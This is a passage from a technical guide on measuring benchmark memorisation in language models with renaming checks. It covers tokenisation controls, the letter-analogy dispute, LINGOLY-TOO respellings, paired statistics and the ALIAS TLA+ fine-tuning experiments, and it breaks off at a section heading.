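Spaces between the symbols can reveal this kind of problem, and researchers have used a similar separation in language puzzles. A two-by-two design combines permuted digits or letters with joined or separated symbols. The ordinary digits need both spacings too, to give each column its own baseline. Here is 58 + 67 in all six forms:

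| | Joined | Separated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 58 + 67 | 5 8 + 6 7 |
| Permuted digits | 69 + 78 | 6 9 + 7 8 |
| Letters | kt + rb | k t + r b |

Comparing each renamed form with the ordinary digits in the same spacing gives four renaming drops, and their pattern suggests a cause:

| Permuted, joined | Permuted, separated | Letters, joined | Letters, separated | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
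| Small | Small | Large | Small | Letters merged into irregular tokens |
| Large | Small | Large | Small | Trouble reading single symbols inside longer tokens |
| Large | Large | Small | Small | Interference from the digits' old values |
| Small | Small | Large | Large | Letters unfamiliar as numerals, whatever the cut |
| Large | Large | Large | Large | Something common to all four, such as lost task familiarity or the work of using the mapping |

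Real results will rarely be this clean, so it helps to compare the sizes of the drops in accuracy. Suppose a model scores 98% on joined ordinary digits and 96% on separated ones. It scores 60% and 62% on permuted digits, and 40% and 70% on letters. Relative to ordinary digits, the drops are 38 points joined and 34 separated for permuted digits, and 58 and 26 for letters. Separation therefore reduces the drop by 4 points for permuted digits and 32 for letters, and the difference of 28 points is a reasonable estimate of the harm from joining the letters. When the symbols are separated, the drop is still 8 points larger for permuted digits than for letters, which suggests interference. The remaining 26 points could come from lost task familiarity or the work of using the mapping, and we can't distinguish these with this design. The subtraction also becomes unreliable when any score is close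 to 0% or 100%.

Putting spaces between symbols still leaves the digit and letter versions with different token counts. Llama 3's tokeniser joins a space to a letter that follows it but not to a digit, so a spaced twenty-digit number takes 39 tokens, but only about 20 when its digits are replaced with letters. OpenAI's tokeniser also keeps the space before a digit separate, splitting "2 + 2 = 4" into seven tokens, two of them single spaces. Line breaks are better separators for these models. Llama 3's tokeniser never joins a line break to a letter or digit that follows it, so putting each symbol on its own line gives 39 tokens in both versions.

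The same design works for names in code or a specification. The experimenter can swap existing names with one another instead of permuting digits, and use random strings instead of letters. Instead of adding spaces, they can compare new names that take one token with those that take several.

### Controls

These precautions apply to most renaming checks:

- **Use symbols that take one token.** Test them where they will appear in the task, with the same spaces and punctuation around them. Then ask the model to copy each one, to catch tokens it hardly knows.
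- **Match the token counts.** Compare the whole prompt and the correct answer in both versions, because a long name that appears once matters less than a short one that appears fifty times. If the counts can't match, and the model is open, cut the original version into smaller tokens until it is as long as the renamed one. The score this costs is an estimate of how much the extra length contributes to the drop.
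- **Put separators in both versions.** If only the renamed version has spaces, the drop combines the effect of the symbols with the effect of the spacing.
- **Rename a task that nobody could have memorised.** As with the fresh sums in the addition check, generate new items of the same kind and difficulty, then apply the same mapping. If the published items drop by 30 points and the new ones by 28, then tokenisation, other added difficulty or lost task familiarity accounts for nearly all of it.
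- **Raise the output limit.** Count the answers that reach it in each version and report them separately from wrong answers. If the renamed version reaches it more often, run both versions again with a higher limit until almost every answer finishes.
- **Look at where the errors fall.** For long numbers, mark the token boundaries and count the wrong digits on either side. Errors that cluster there, like GPT-3.5's wrong fourth digits, point to the tokeniser.

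## Checking that the renamed version is not simply harder

Matching the tokens removes one source of added difficulty, but a renamed task can still require more work. The experimenter therefore needs to know whether a solver with no memory of the test would also do worse on the renamed version. They can give both versions to people, or remove the extra work from the model's task and see whether its score recovers.

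Suppose people who have never seen the test lose *H* points when its symbols change. If the change makes the task equally harder for people and models, *H* estimates *C*, the points the model loses for reasons other than memory. The model's drop minus *H* then estimates how much memory contributed. But some work is easy for people and hard for a language model, and a long dispute about letter puzzles shows why this matters.

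### Letter analogies

In a letter analogy, the solver sees one string change into another and must make the same change to a third. If a b c d becomes a b c e, then i j k l should become i j k m. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 students. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of puzzle, and the researchers concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

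Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have trained on similar puzzles. They shuffled the alphabet and stated the new order in every prompt:

xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

In this alphabet, the puzzle above becomes x y l k → x y l w, and the solver must change t n j r in the same way. The right answer is t n j q, because q follows r in the new order. A solver that follows the usual alphabet out of habit would answer t n j s. A solver might also answer t n j w if it read the rule as "replace the last letter with w". Because the prompt gives the new order, the shuffled puzzle differs from the original only in the names of its letters.

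Hodel and West also widened the steps from one letter to two, so that a b c d became a b c f. This changes the task itself, and their main comparison combined it with the shuffled alphabet. In that comparison, GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six types of puzzle. The only type with no significant loss was removing a repeated letter, which doesn't require knowing the alphabet.

The first author of the original study had expected people to find the new puzzles much harder too, but the 121 students Hodel and West tested did about as well on them as on the originals. However, when Webb and colleagues later gave puzzles in the same shuffled alphabet to two groups of almost 100 people, the group with two-letter steps did significantly worse than the group with one-letter steps.

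Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, kept the one-letter steps and varied only the alphabet. They made seven alphabets each with 2, 5, 10 and 20 letters moved, and two more from non-letter symbols. As more letters moved, human accuracy stayed roughly level, while all three GPT models became less accurate. Across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people averaged 75.3%, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%.

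The models' average scores fell sharply again with the symbols. But the symbol puzzles covered only two of the six types, so some of the drop may come from the different mix of puzzles.

In their comprehension checks, Lewis and Mitchell asked which letter comes just after or just before a given one. In every alphabet, GPT-4 was right at least 99% of the time on the first question and 93% on the second. GPT-3.5 did worse. When two letters had moved, it named the letter before correctly in only 49% of the cases that involved a moved letter. Hodel and West used a more lenient check. They counted GPT-3 as able to process the changes because it kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on all but one type of puzzle when they made smaller changes.

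Lewis and Mitchell's longer study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), shows that the human advantage depends on the puzzles being simple. When the third string also differed from the first in another way, such as being longer or running backwards, people's average fell to 35.8%. On these harder puzzles, people also did substantially worse with symbols than with letters. A human baseline for easy puzzles therefore doesn't apply to hard ones.

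### Does a shuffled alphabet require counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the new puzzles tested something besides analogy. They argued that a model must convert each letter into its position in the new alphabet to solve them, and that language models are known to be bad at counting items in a list. They let GPT-4 write and run code, but did not tell it to use code or mention positions. GPT-4 usually wrote a short program that looked up each letter's position, then worked out the rule from those numbers.

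With code, GPT-4 solved 70 of 120 puzzles, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from people's. The table gives the number GPT-4 solved out of ten for each type and step size.

| Type of change | One-letter steps | Two-letter steps |
|---|---|---|
| Add the next letter | 10 | 1 |
| Replace the last letter with a later one | 10 | 9 |
| Replace the first letter with an earlier one | 8 | 8 |
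| Remove a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Replace a letter that breaks the sequence | 0 | 0 |
| Put the letters in order | 3 | 3 |

The one poor score in the first row supports the counting explanation. In the nine puzzles that GPT-4 got wrong, it assumed the step was one letter instead of using code to measure it. It did use code in the puzzle it got right.

The zeros in the fifth row are partly due to how the answers were marked. In 16 of those 20 puzzles, GPT-4 followed a different rule that also fitted the example, such as replacing the letter in a particular position with a particular new letter. In a sample of human errors from Lewis and Mitchell's first study, 39% also followed a valid alternative rule.

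The journal version, by Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), added several controls. GPT-4 scored 21.7% without code. The version that could run code scored 22.5% when told not to run any, so the improvement came from running code and not from another difference between the versions. Writing out its reasoning helped GPT-4 a little, but it still did worse than people. GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time when asked how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, with distances of at most two places.

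Webb and colleagues also checked for contamination, because Hodel and West's puzzles were online before this GPT-4's training data ended. They tried a second shuffled alphabet with code and an earlier GPT-4 without code, and the results hardly changed.

Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the puzzles require counting. A solver can continue a sequence by finding its last letter in the list and reading the one after it, without knowing that b is sixth. Their comprehension checks support this, since GPT-4 could nearly always name the next letter.

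The two results are easier to reconcile if we divide the puzzle into two steps. The solver first has to notice that w comes straight after k, and then has to find the letter straight after r. GPT-4 could do the second step, which is all that Lewis and Mitchell's check covers, but it mostly could not do the first, which Webb and colleagues tested with their question about distances. The two teams used different versions of GPT-4, so this comparison is only approximate. A comprehension check should therefore test every operation the task requires, including both recognising and applying a relation.

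In the code experiment, turning letters into positions removes the counting, but it also turns an unfamiliar puzzle into a familiar one. The example above becomes 1 2 3 4 → 1 2 3 5, and the model must then change 9 10 11 12. Webb and colleagues accept this and reply that people also solve new problems by recasting them in familiar terms. That is a reasonable defence of GPT-4's ability to reason by analogy, but the recovery could still come from easier counting, familiar symbols or both.

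A better way to remove the extra work would be to list which letter follows each one in the new alphabet, as in "after k comes w, after w comes b". The model would not have to count, and the list would contain no numbers. The ordinary version should include the same kind of list, so that the model gets equal help in both.

Several of Lewis and Mitchell's findings still hold after the reply. People coped with a shuffled alphabet on simple puzzles without any tools, and the GPT models of the time did not. The models therefore either depended on having memorized the alphabet, which is task familiarity, or had trouble using an unfamiliar list. Neither explanation implies that they remembered particular puzzles. Since GPT-4 could find the rule in many puzzles once it had the letters' positions, its low scores without code are poor evidence that it couldn't reason by analogy. The dispute is about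 models from 2022 to 2024, none of which were reasoning models.

### Symbols without an order

Lewis and Mitchell's longer study also renamed symbols in a task that needs no alphabet. The solver sees a three-by-three grid of digits with one empty cell and must work out the pattern. One version replaced the digits with other symbols. Another kept the digits but allowed the empty cell to be anywhere, not just at the bottom right.

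| Solver | Digits | Other symbols | Empty cell moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 79.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |

New symbols lowered the models' scores by about two points, while moving the empty cell lowered them by 33. GPT-4 had correctly located the empty cell in all nine comprehension checks, so it had not simply misread the grid.

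The symbol version left out patterns in which the digits count up or down, because the new symbols have no order. The models therefore did not have to use an unfamiliar sequence, and their accuracy barely fell. GPT-3 had likewise kept its accuracy at removing repeated letters. These results suggest that the shuffled alphabet was hard because of its new order and that new symbols alone had little effect on accuracy. They also show that a model can pass a renaming check and still depend heavily on the usual layout of a task.

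### Respelling a language without breaking it

Renaming language puzzles takes more care than renaming letter strings, because a poor renaming can make the puzzles much harder for everyone. In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) respelled 82 problems from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, which sets school students puzzles like the earlier Welsh one. They swapped letters within each language, changed the answers to match, and replaced the language's name with "Language X". Most problems have six respelled versions, and the full set has 6,995 question parts, including the originals.

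One of the problems is about the Turkish suffix meaning "without". Its vowel depends on the last vowel of the word before it:

| Last vowel of the word | Suffix |
|---|---|
| e or i | -siz |
| a or ı | -sız |
| o or u | -suz |
| ö or ü | -süz |

For example, in Turkish *ev* means "house" and *evsiz* means "homeless". The suffix's vowel matches the word's last vowel in whether the speaker rounds the lips and whether the tongue is towards the front or back of the mouth. A solver who notices this can predict the suffix for a word whose last vowel never appeared in the examples.

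The respelling must therefore replace each matching pair of vowels with another matching pair. If e and i become o and u, *evsiz* turns into *ovsuz*, and the suffix vowel still goes naturally with the one before it. If e became o but i became a, the word would be *ovsaz*. A solver could still learn from examples that a follows o, but would have no reason to expect it, and might be unable to work out cases the examples leave out.

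Both respellings are one-to-one and keep the answer key consistent with the question. The second fails because a renaming must also preserve unstated conventions, including the sounds of the letters. No general rule covers this, so Khouja and colleagues wrote a separate set of rules for each problem. In a Somali problem, for instance, t changes to d after any of four consonants made far back in the mouth. The rules for that problem allowed those four to be swapped only with one another and kept t and d unchanged.

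The respelled problems also keep words that legitimately help solvers get started. In a problem about Taa, a language of southern Africa, many contestants had started by guessing that *bòkòsè* meant "box". Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample of the respelled problems and confirmed that the same steps still solved them.

### How much the models lost

An answer counted as correct only if it matched the key exactly. The best models scored about 0.59 on the original problems. The highest score on the respelled problems was 0.48, by GPT-5, a model from August 2025. GPT-5 got 81% of the easiest respelled problems right but less than 31% of the hardest.

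More written reasoning helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.44 on the respelled problems when it reasoned before answering and 0.30 when it didn't.

Khouja and colleagues also scored each model on the respelling where it did worst. GPT-5's score fell to 0.29, which they take as a sign that its reasoning is brittle. But choosing the worst of six attempts would lower the score of any solver that makes occasional random mistakes. Scoring the worst of six attempts at the same spelling would show how much of the fall comes from random mistakes alone.

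### The trial with people

Khouja and colleagues tested whether respelling itself makes the problems harder by running a randomised trial with 172 people, all of whom had a degree and spoke only English. Each person had up to 45 minutes to work on one problem, chosen from six of the easier ones. Half received the original version and half a respelled one. The average score was 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the respelled versions, a drop of 5.7 points.

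The paper gives two different results for the models on the same six problems. The appendix reports a drop from 27.8% to 15.0%, about twice the human drop. The main text reports a drop from 45% to 37% (8.6 points before rounding), and only 5.8 points for reasoning models. Subtracting the human drop leaves about seven points that memory might explain in the appendix result, about three in the main-text result, and almost none for the reasoning models.

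After adjusting for which problem each person received, Khouja and colleagues estimated the drop in human scores at 5.8 points with a standard error of 3.1, so the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 12 points. Halving that range would take roughly four times as many people, or nearly 700.

The problems were also very hard for people, and only half of the participants beat random guessing, which would earn 9.2% on average. People's scores fell from 12.5 points above chance to 6.8, a loss of almost half their margin, while the models in the appendix lost about two-thirds of theirs. Respelling may therefore matter more to people than the drop of 5.7 points suggests. A baseline is more informative when people solve around half of the original items, because their scores can then clearly rise or fall.

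People may also lose points for reasons that don't apply to models, or gain them from knowledge that the experimenter meant to exclude:

- Participants tended to spend less time on the respelled problems, perhaps because the strange spelling discouraged them.
- Some could use English to help with the originals. The problem about Umbrian, an ancient language of Italy, includes the Latin word *urbs*, which resembles "urban".
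- The two medallists found the new spellings disorienting because they already knew the old ones. Experts who know a test are therefore good judges of whether the renamed version is solvable, but poor subjects for measuring its difficulty.

### Broken words or lost knowledge

Respelling also changes how the tokeniser splits the words. Khouja and colleagues tested this on Aya-23-35B, an open model built for 23 languages, by putting dashes between the characters or giving each character its own token.

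| Spelling | Usual tokens | Dashes between characters | One token per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.053 |
| Respelled | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.035 |

Separating the characters slightly lowered the score on the respelled problems, when it should have raised it if awkward tokens had caused the loss. The gap between the two spellings narrowed only because the score on the original problems fell by more. This is weak evidence against a tokenisation effect, since Aya could solve very few of the problems in any form. Aya also gave more answers that the marking program could not process when the characters were separated.

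Averaged over all the models, respelling lowered scores by 59 points on a Japanese problem, 59 on a Finnish one and 57 on an Italian one. On the two hardest levels of problem, the drop was significantly larger for languages with more speakers. We would expect this if the models were using what they had learned about the language, because widely spoken languages usually have more text to train on. If respelling only made the problems harder to read, the number of speakers should not matter.

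Tokenisation could also produce some of this pattern. Tokenisers have more whole-word tokens for languages common in their data, so respelling breaks up more words in Italian than in a language with few speakers.

Khouja and colleagues also showed GPT-4o's prior knowledge of the languages directly by removing the examples that solvers need and leaving only the questions. On questions that are hard to guess, GPT-4o still got 7% right in the original spelling and 1% after respelling. For instance, it correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without any examples.

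### Five unpublished problems

Scores on published problems may drop because respelling stops the model from using its knowledge of a language such as Welsh, or because it stops the model from recalling the problem and its answer. To separate these explanations, Khouja and colleagues obtained five problems from the 2025 contest before they appeared online and respelled them in the same way.

| Model | Original | Respelled | Drop in points |
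|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 15% | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 9% | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 25% | 20% | 5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 10% | 8% | 2 |

These models finished training before the problems came out, so they could not have memorised the answers, and the drop in their scores after respelling cannot be due to losing that help. But a model that had learned something of the language could still use that knowledge on a new problem, and would lose the advantage when the spelling changed. The drop must come from losing that advantage, from added difficulty, or from both.

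The average drop here is six points, about the same as people lost on the easier problems, so these five problems alone can't rule out added difficulty as the whole cause. The larger drops for widely spoken languages and GPT-4o's correct answers without examples strengthen the case for language knowledge. Khouja and colleagues describe the drop as comparable to the one on the published problems, which suggests that item memory played little part in the published problems either. With only five problems, though, a modest contribution would be easy to miss.

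Unpublished problems serve the same purpose here as the fresh sums in the addition check, but a linguist has to write each language puzzle, whereas an experimenter can easily generate thousands of sums.

### Newer models on the original puzzles

In *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), Majmudar and Filatova tested newer models, with default settings, on 53 puzzles from the same contest in their original spelling. Gemini 3 Flash scored 73.0%, GPT-5.4 42.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 31.3%. The contestants' average was 48.4%. The models' scores include any benefit from knowing the languages, and the puzzle selection differs from LINGOLY-TOO's, so they are not directly comparable with GPT-5's 0.48.

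Majmudar and Filatova kept the original words but made the puzzles harder by deleting a single example, and told the models to decline any question they could no longer answer. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains *hoti*, the word for "is". Two of the questions require that word, so without the example, a solver can't answer them from the puzzle alone, but someone who knows Pali still can.

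The models rarely declined to answer. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well on a shortened version as on the full one, although it had judged the shortened version unsolvable in a separate test where it was shown the answer key. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 70% on the full version to 90% on the shortened one.

This may be a sign of outside knowledge, but the scores have simpler explanations. Each deletion affects only some of a puzzle's questions, so the total might not change if the model had already got those wrong. Each model attempted each version only once, and removing information is unlikely to have improved the Cherokee score, so that rise probably reflects ordinary variation between attempts. Scoring only the questions that depend on the deleted example, over several attempts, would make the test much more informative. If a model answered those questions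 correctly in the original spelling but failed when the same shortened puzzle was respelled, its correct answers probably came from knowledge of the language.

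## Finding out what caused a drop

A language model may answer the same question differently on different attempts, so the experimenter first has to check that a drop is larger than chance would produce. Pairing each renamed item with its original makes this easier, because the experimenter can then look at the pairs where the result changed.

Suppose that a test has 100 items and a model attempts each version once:

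| | Right after renaming | Wrong after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| **Right originally** | 58 | 12 |
| **Wrong originally** | 4 | 26 |

The score falls from 70% to 62%, a drop of 8 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of such a paired difference, which measures how far chance is likely to move it. Let *d*<sub>i</sub> be 1 for a lost item, −1 for a gained item and 0 for an unchanged one, and let *d̄* be their average. Then for *n* items

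SE = √( Σ(*d*<sub>i</sub> − *d̄*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1)) ).

Here the sum is 15.36, so the standard error is √(15.36 / 9,900), or 3.9 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the drop, from about 0.3 to 15.7 points. If the experimenter treated the scores as coming from two unrelated tests, the interval would run from −5.1 to 21.1 points. Pairing narrows the interval because an item that is hard in one version is usually hard in the other.

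A sign test uses only the 16 items that changed. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time, so *p* is 0.08. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) describes McNemar's test, which is similar and uses the same two counts. The interval just excludes zero, but the sign test's *p* is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The interval uses an approximation that is rough with so few changes, so it is safer to rely on the sign test. The drop may well be real, but the evidence is weak, and the true figure could be 1 point or 15.

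### Several mappings and several attempts

Suppose renaming has no effect, and the model solves 32 of the items half the time in either version. A single attempt at each version will then produce about 8 losses and 8 gains by chance. Repeated attempts distinguish the items the model reliably loses from those it solves only half the time in either version.

They do not help with an unlucky mapping, such as the dictionary words that ruined one model's scores on Reversi and Othello. That requires several mappings per item. With *J* mappings for each item, *K* attempts at each mapping and *J* × *K* attempts at the original, the variance of the measured drop (the square of its standard error) is roughly

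(*V*<sub>items</sub> + *V*<sub>mappings</sub>/*J* + 2*V*<sub>answers</sub>/(*JK*)) / *n*.

The first term reflects real differences between items in how much renaming matters. The second reflects the choice of symbols, and the third reflects luck in individual answers. In the example above, the three terms add up to 0.155. If they were 0.02, 0.025 and 0.11, other designs would give these results:

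| Design | Answers per item in each version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One mapping, one attempt | 1 | Drop ± 7.7 points |
| One mapping, 20 attempts | 20 | Drop ± 4.4 points |
| Five mappings, four attempts each | 20 | Drop ± 3.4 points |

The last two designs use the same number of attempts, but spreading them over five mappings gives a more precise result. The formula assumes that every item has its own mappings. If the whole test uses one set of symbols, an unlucky symbol can affect many items at once, and the only way to detect this is to test more sets.

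In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) finds that two typical models must differ by about 11 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, to be distinguishable from single attempts without pairing. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with many attempts reduces it to between 2 and 4. The calculation is the same for one model on two versions of a test. Lowering the temperature, the setting that makes a model's answers vary, is a poor substitute for repeated attempts. Miller explains that it can change the score, or turn random variation that would average out into fixed differences between items that remain however many attempts are made.

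Twenty answers to each of 100 items give at most 100 independent observations, so the experimenter should average the answers to each item before calculating the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle to paraphrases by resampling whole questions. The analysis should also account for groups of related items. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled after allowing for the groups. In a test of renamed code, functions from one project form such a group, and *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) describes an analysis that groups them by project.

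Even the precision of an experiment can vary between runs. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Asjad (2026) gave a model the same inputs a second time. The conclusions held, but the smallest effect the experiment could detect grew by 44%.

### Grading by name and by behaviour

A drop too large to be chance could come from reliance on memory, added difficulty or faulty marking. *ALIAS* (Bisharat and colleagues, October 2026) is the most thorough attempt to separate these causes. In each task, a language model reads an English description of a system and writes a TLA+ specification for it. A model checker then tests the specification against a list of properties, which a configuration file identifies by name.

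The researchers began with 146 specifications from public repositories and kept the 111 whose renamed copies still passed the parser and the model checker. They replaced 1,788 names with random strings of the same length, because TLA+ groups conditions by the column in which each one starts. They also replaced names in the descriptions but left ordinary words alone, because replacing every match would have damaged 45 descriptions, for example by turning Lamport's Bakery algorithm into "Lamport's Yodacz algorithm". A description of a barrier still used the word "barrier", so the model no longer had the author's labels but could still tell what kind of system it had to specify.

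Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 each wrote five specifications for every task in each version. With the benchmark's own grading, Opus 4.8 scored as follows:

| Tasks | Original | Renamed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 111 | 28.3% | 18.2% | 10.1 |
| 78 with a required name missing from the description | 11.3% | 0.0% | 11.3 |
| 33 that state every required name | 68.5% | 61.2% | 7.3 |

The overall drop has a 95% interval of 5.0 to 15.7 points. Opus 4.8 did worse on 18 tasks and better on two, which is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0004). GPT-5's score fell from 9.2% to 7.0%, with an interval of −0.4 to 4.7 points for the drop. Under the usual interpretation of a renaming check, about a third of Opus 4.8's score came from memory.

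The second row suggests a different explanation. On those 78 tasks, the configuration file required at least one name that the model was not given. In the original version, a model could guess some of these names, since 77 of the 333 missing names follow conventions such as "TypeOK". After renaming, every missing name was a random string, so no answer could pass. These tasks account for 7.9 of the 10.1 points. However, a model that had memorised the published file would also know its names, so this grading cannot distinguish guessing from recall.

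Bisharat and colleagues therefore regraded the same answers by behaviour, meaning the sequences of states that a specification permits. The new grader matches the variables in the model's answer with those in the reference specification, trying up to 60 pairings. It then checks that the reference permits every sequence the answer permits, and vice versa. Without the second check, a system that never did anything could pass. The grader accepted all 90 renamed references that it could process and rejected all 105 deliberately altered ones. The altered ones were fairly easy to reject, because the researchers kept only those that reached a different number of states.

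On the 90 tasks that both methods cover, most of the drop disappeared:

| Model | Drop graded by name | Drop graded by behaviour | 95% interval, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 10.4 | 3.1 | −0.9 to 7.3 |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −3.6 to 3.3 |

Scored by behaviour, Opus 4.8 fell from 38.4% to 35.3%. It did worse on nine tasks and better on three, and a sign test on that split gives a *p* of about 0.15. GPT-5 scored 10.9% on both versions, but so low a score left little room for a drop, and the interval still allows for a loss of about a third of its correct answers.

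Grading by name accepts an answer that defines "TypeOK" as a statement that is always true, which makes the property worthless. Grading by behaviour can reject a correct answer that uses TRUE and FALSE where the reference uses 1 and 0. When the researchers also counted every answer that passed only by name as correct, Opus 4.8's drop was 5.1 points, with an interval of 0.4 to 10.2, so a small real drop is quite possible.

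Two further tests were meant to find the cause of the drop. In the first, Opus 4.8 proposed meaningful new names, like those a person might choose. Graded by name on the 77 tasks where these worked, it scored 30.1% with the original names, 19.7% with random strings and 20.0% with the meaningful names. Graded by behaviour on 61 tasks, it scored 39.0% with random strings and 37.7% with meaningful names. Losing the meaning of the names therefore seems to have had little effect on its scores, perhaps because the descriptions still explained the system in ordinary words.

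The second test checked directly for item memory. The researchers gave Opus 4.8 the first 40% of each published file and asked it to continue the text exactly. For 46 files, it reproduced at least 50 tokens in a row. Because TLA+ files share a lot of standard text, it also did this for 25 of the renamed copies, which it could not have seen before. When graded by name, scores fell 8.7 points after renaming on the 46 tasks with long matches and 11.1 points on the other 65. If recall of the files had caused the drop, scores should have fallen more on the tasks with long matches.

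### Training one copy on each half

After these tests, the cause of any remaining drop is still uncertain, because nobody outside Anthropic knows which specifications Opus 4.8 trained on. The unpublished language puzzles avoided this problem because they were new, but new items may be easier or harder than old ones. Bisharat and colleagues kept the items the same and controlled the training instead.

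They split the 111 tasks at random into two halves and trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model. Both copies trained on 292 other specifications, and each also trained on a different half of the tasks, going through the material three times. Each task therefore appeared in this training for only one of the two copies.

Let *c*<sub>s</sub> be a copy's success rate on the original version of task *s*, and *r*<sub>s</sub> its success rate on the renamed version. The difference in differences is

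DiD = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>s</sub> [ (*c*<sub>s</sub> − *r*<sub>s</sub>)<sub>seen</sub> − (*c*<sub>s</sub> − *r*<sub>s</sub>)<sub>unseen</sub> ].

The first bracket is the renaming drop for the copy trained on the task, and the second is the drop for the copy that was not. If new names make the task harder by the same amount for both, the first drop is (*M* − *M′*) + *C* and the second is *C*. Subtracting the second from the first leaves *M* − *M′*, the memory that renaming removed.

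When answers were graded by behaviour, renaming lowered Qwen's score by 4.9 points on unseen tasks (interval 2.0 to 8.4). The drop was 3.3 points larger on seen tasks (interval −0.2 to 7.3), for a total of 8.2 points. An experimenter who tested only seen tasks and attributed the whole drop to memory would get a figure about two and a half times the 3.3-point estimate of memory's effect.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma 4 31B, for which they report all four scores:

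| | Original | Renamed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen tasks | 22.0% | 17.1% | 4.9 |
| Unseen tasks | 14.0% | 12.7% | 1.3 |
| Difference | 8.0 | 4.4 | 3.6 |

The interval for the unseen drop is −2.0 to 4.9 points, and the interval for the difference in differences is −0.9 to 8.2. At face value, memory explains about three-quarters of Gemma's drop on seen tasks but 40% of Qwen's, so no standard correction would work for other models. Subtracting Qwen's 4.9 points from the 3.1 that Opus 4.8 lost, for example, would make memory's contribution negative.

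Grading by name gave differences of 3.5 points for Qwen and 5.8 for Gemma, and both intervals exclude zero. But a copy trained on a specification could also learn the names missing from its description, so the same grading problem may explain part of these larger differences.

The subtraction is also valid only if new names lower both copies' scores by the same number of points. They might instead remove the same share of each copy's correct answers, in which case the copy with more correct answers would lose more points. Training on a task raised Qwen's score on the original version by 7.6 points. All the success rates in the experiment were between 7% and 23%, so Qwen's score on the original version of unseen tasks must have been between about 12% and 15%. The 4.9 points it lost on those tasks were therefore 32% to 41% of its correct answers. The same share of the extra 7.6 points is 2.4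 to 3.1 points, which is most of the 3.3-point difference. For Gemma, the same calculation accounts for only 0.7 of the 3.6 points.

### What the probabilities add

Correct specifications were rare, so Bisharat and colleagues also measured the probability each copy assigned to the reference specification. For Qwen, training on a task raised the average log-probability of each token by 0.34 in the original version and 0.18 in the renamed one, which made tokens about 40% and 20% more probable on average. The difference in differences was 0.16, with an interval of 0.13 to 0.19, and it was positive for all 110 tasks tested. For Gemma, it was 0.15.

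This is much clearer evidence that renaming removes memory, although part of the effect is that the copies had learned the old names. On the rest of the text, which renaming left unchanged, training raised Qwen's log-probability by 0.31 before renaming and 0.24 after it. Renaming therefore weakened the model's memory of the surrounding text too, but about three-quarters of it remained. These figures don't measure how many points memory added, because a model that gives the reference a higher probability is not necessarily more likely to write a correct specification.

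The limit on output length probably doesn't explain the drop in Qwen's scores. Qwen's answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, which cut short 17% to 19% of its answers to the renamed tasks and 14% to 17% of its answers to the originals. On the 43 tasks where no answer was cut short, the unseen drop was 9.8 points and the difference in differences was 7.4, both larger than across all tasks. However, these tasks also had shorter specifications, which may be easier to memorise.

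### How far fine-tuning resembles pretraining

This extra training, or fine-tuning, only roughly imitates what happens when a developer collects a benchmark from the web. Each training example paired a specification with the description used in the test, whereas a model that learns from a public repository would usually see only the file. So the researchers trained another pair of Qwen copies on the files alone. Training on a task now raised the score by just 2.7 points, and the difference in differences was also 2.7. Both intervals included zero. The log-probabilities still showed some memory, with a difference in differences of 0.08.

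Renaming lowered scores on unseen tasks by only 0.4 points for this pair, compared with 4.9 for the first. Neither pair had trained on these tasks, so the size of the drop may depend on details of the training that have little to do with them. The intervals overlap, and they account only for the choice of tasks. They don't include variation between training runs, because the researchers trained each copy only once.

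The training method may also understate the effect of memory. It froze the model's original weights, the numbers set during pretraining, and adjusted a small set of additional ones. Pretraining changes all the original weights and may produce stronger memory.

The "unseen" tasks were unseen only during fine-tuning. They came from public repositories, so they may have been in Qwen's and Gemma's pretraining data, and some of the drop on these tasks could also come from lost recall. Both copies had also been trained on 292 specifications with ordinary names, so some of the drop could occur because renaming made the task less familiar. An experimenter could rule out recall from pretraining by repeating the experiment with newly written tasks.

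### Comparing drops with familiarity

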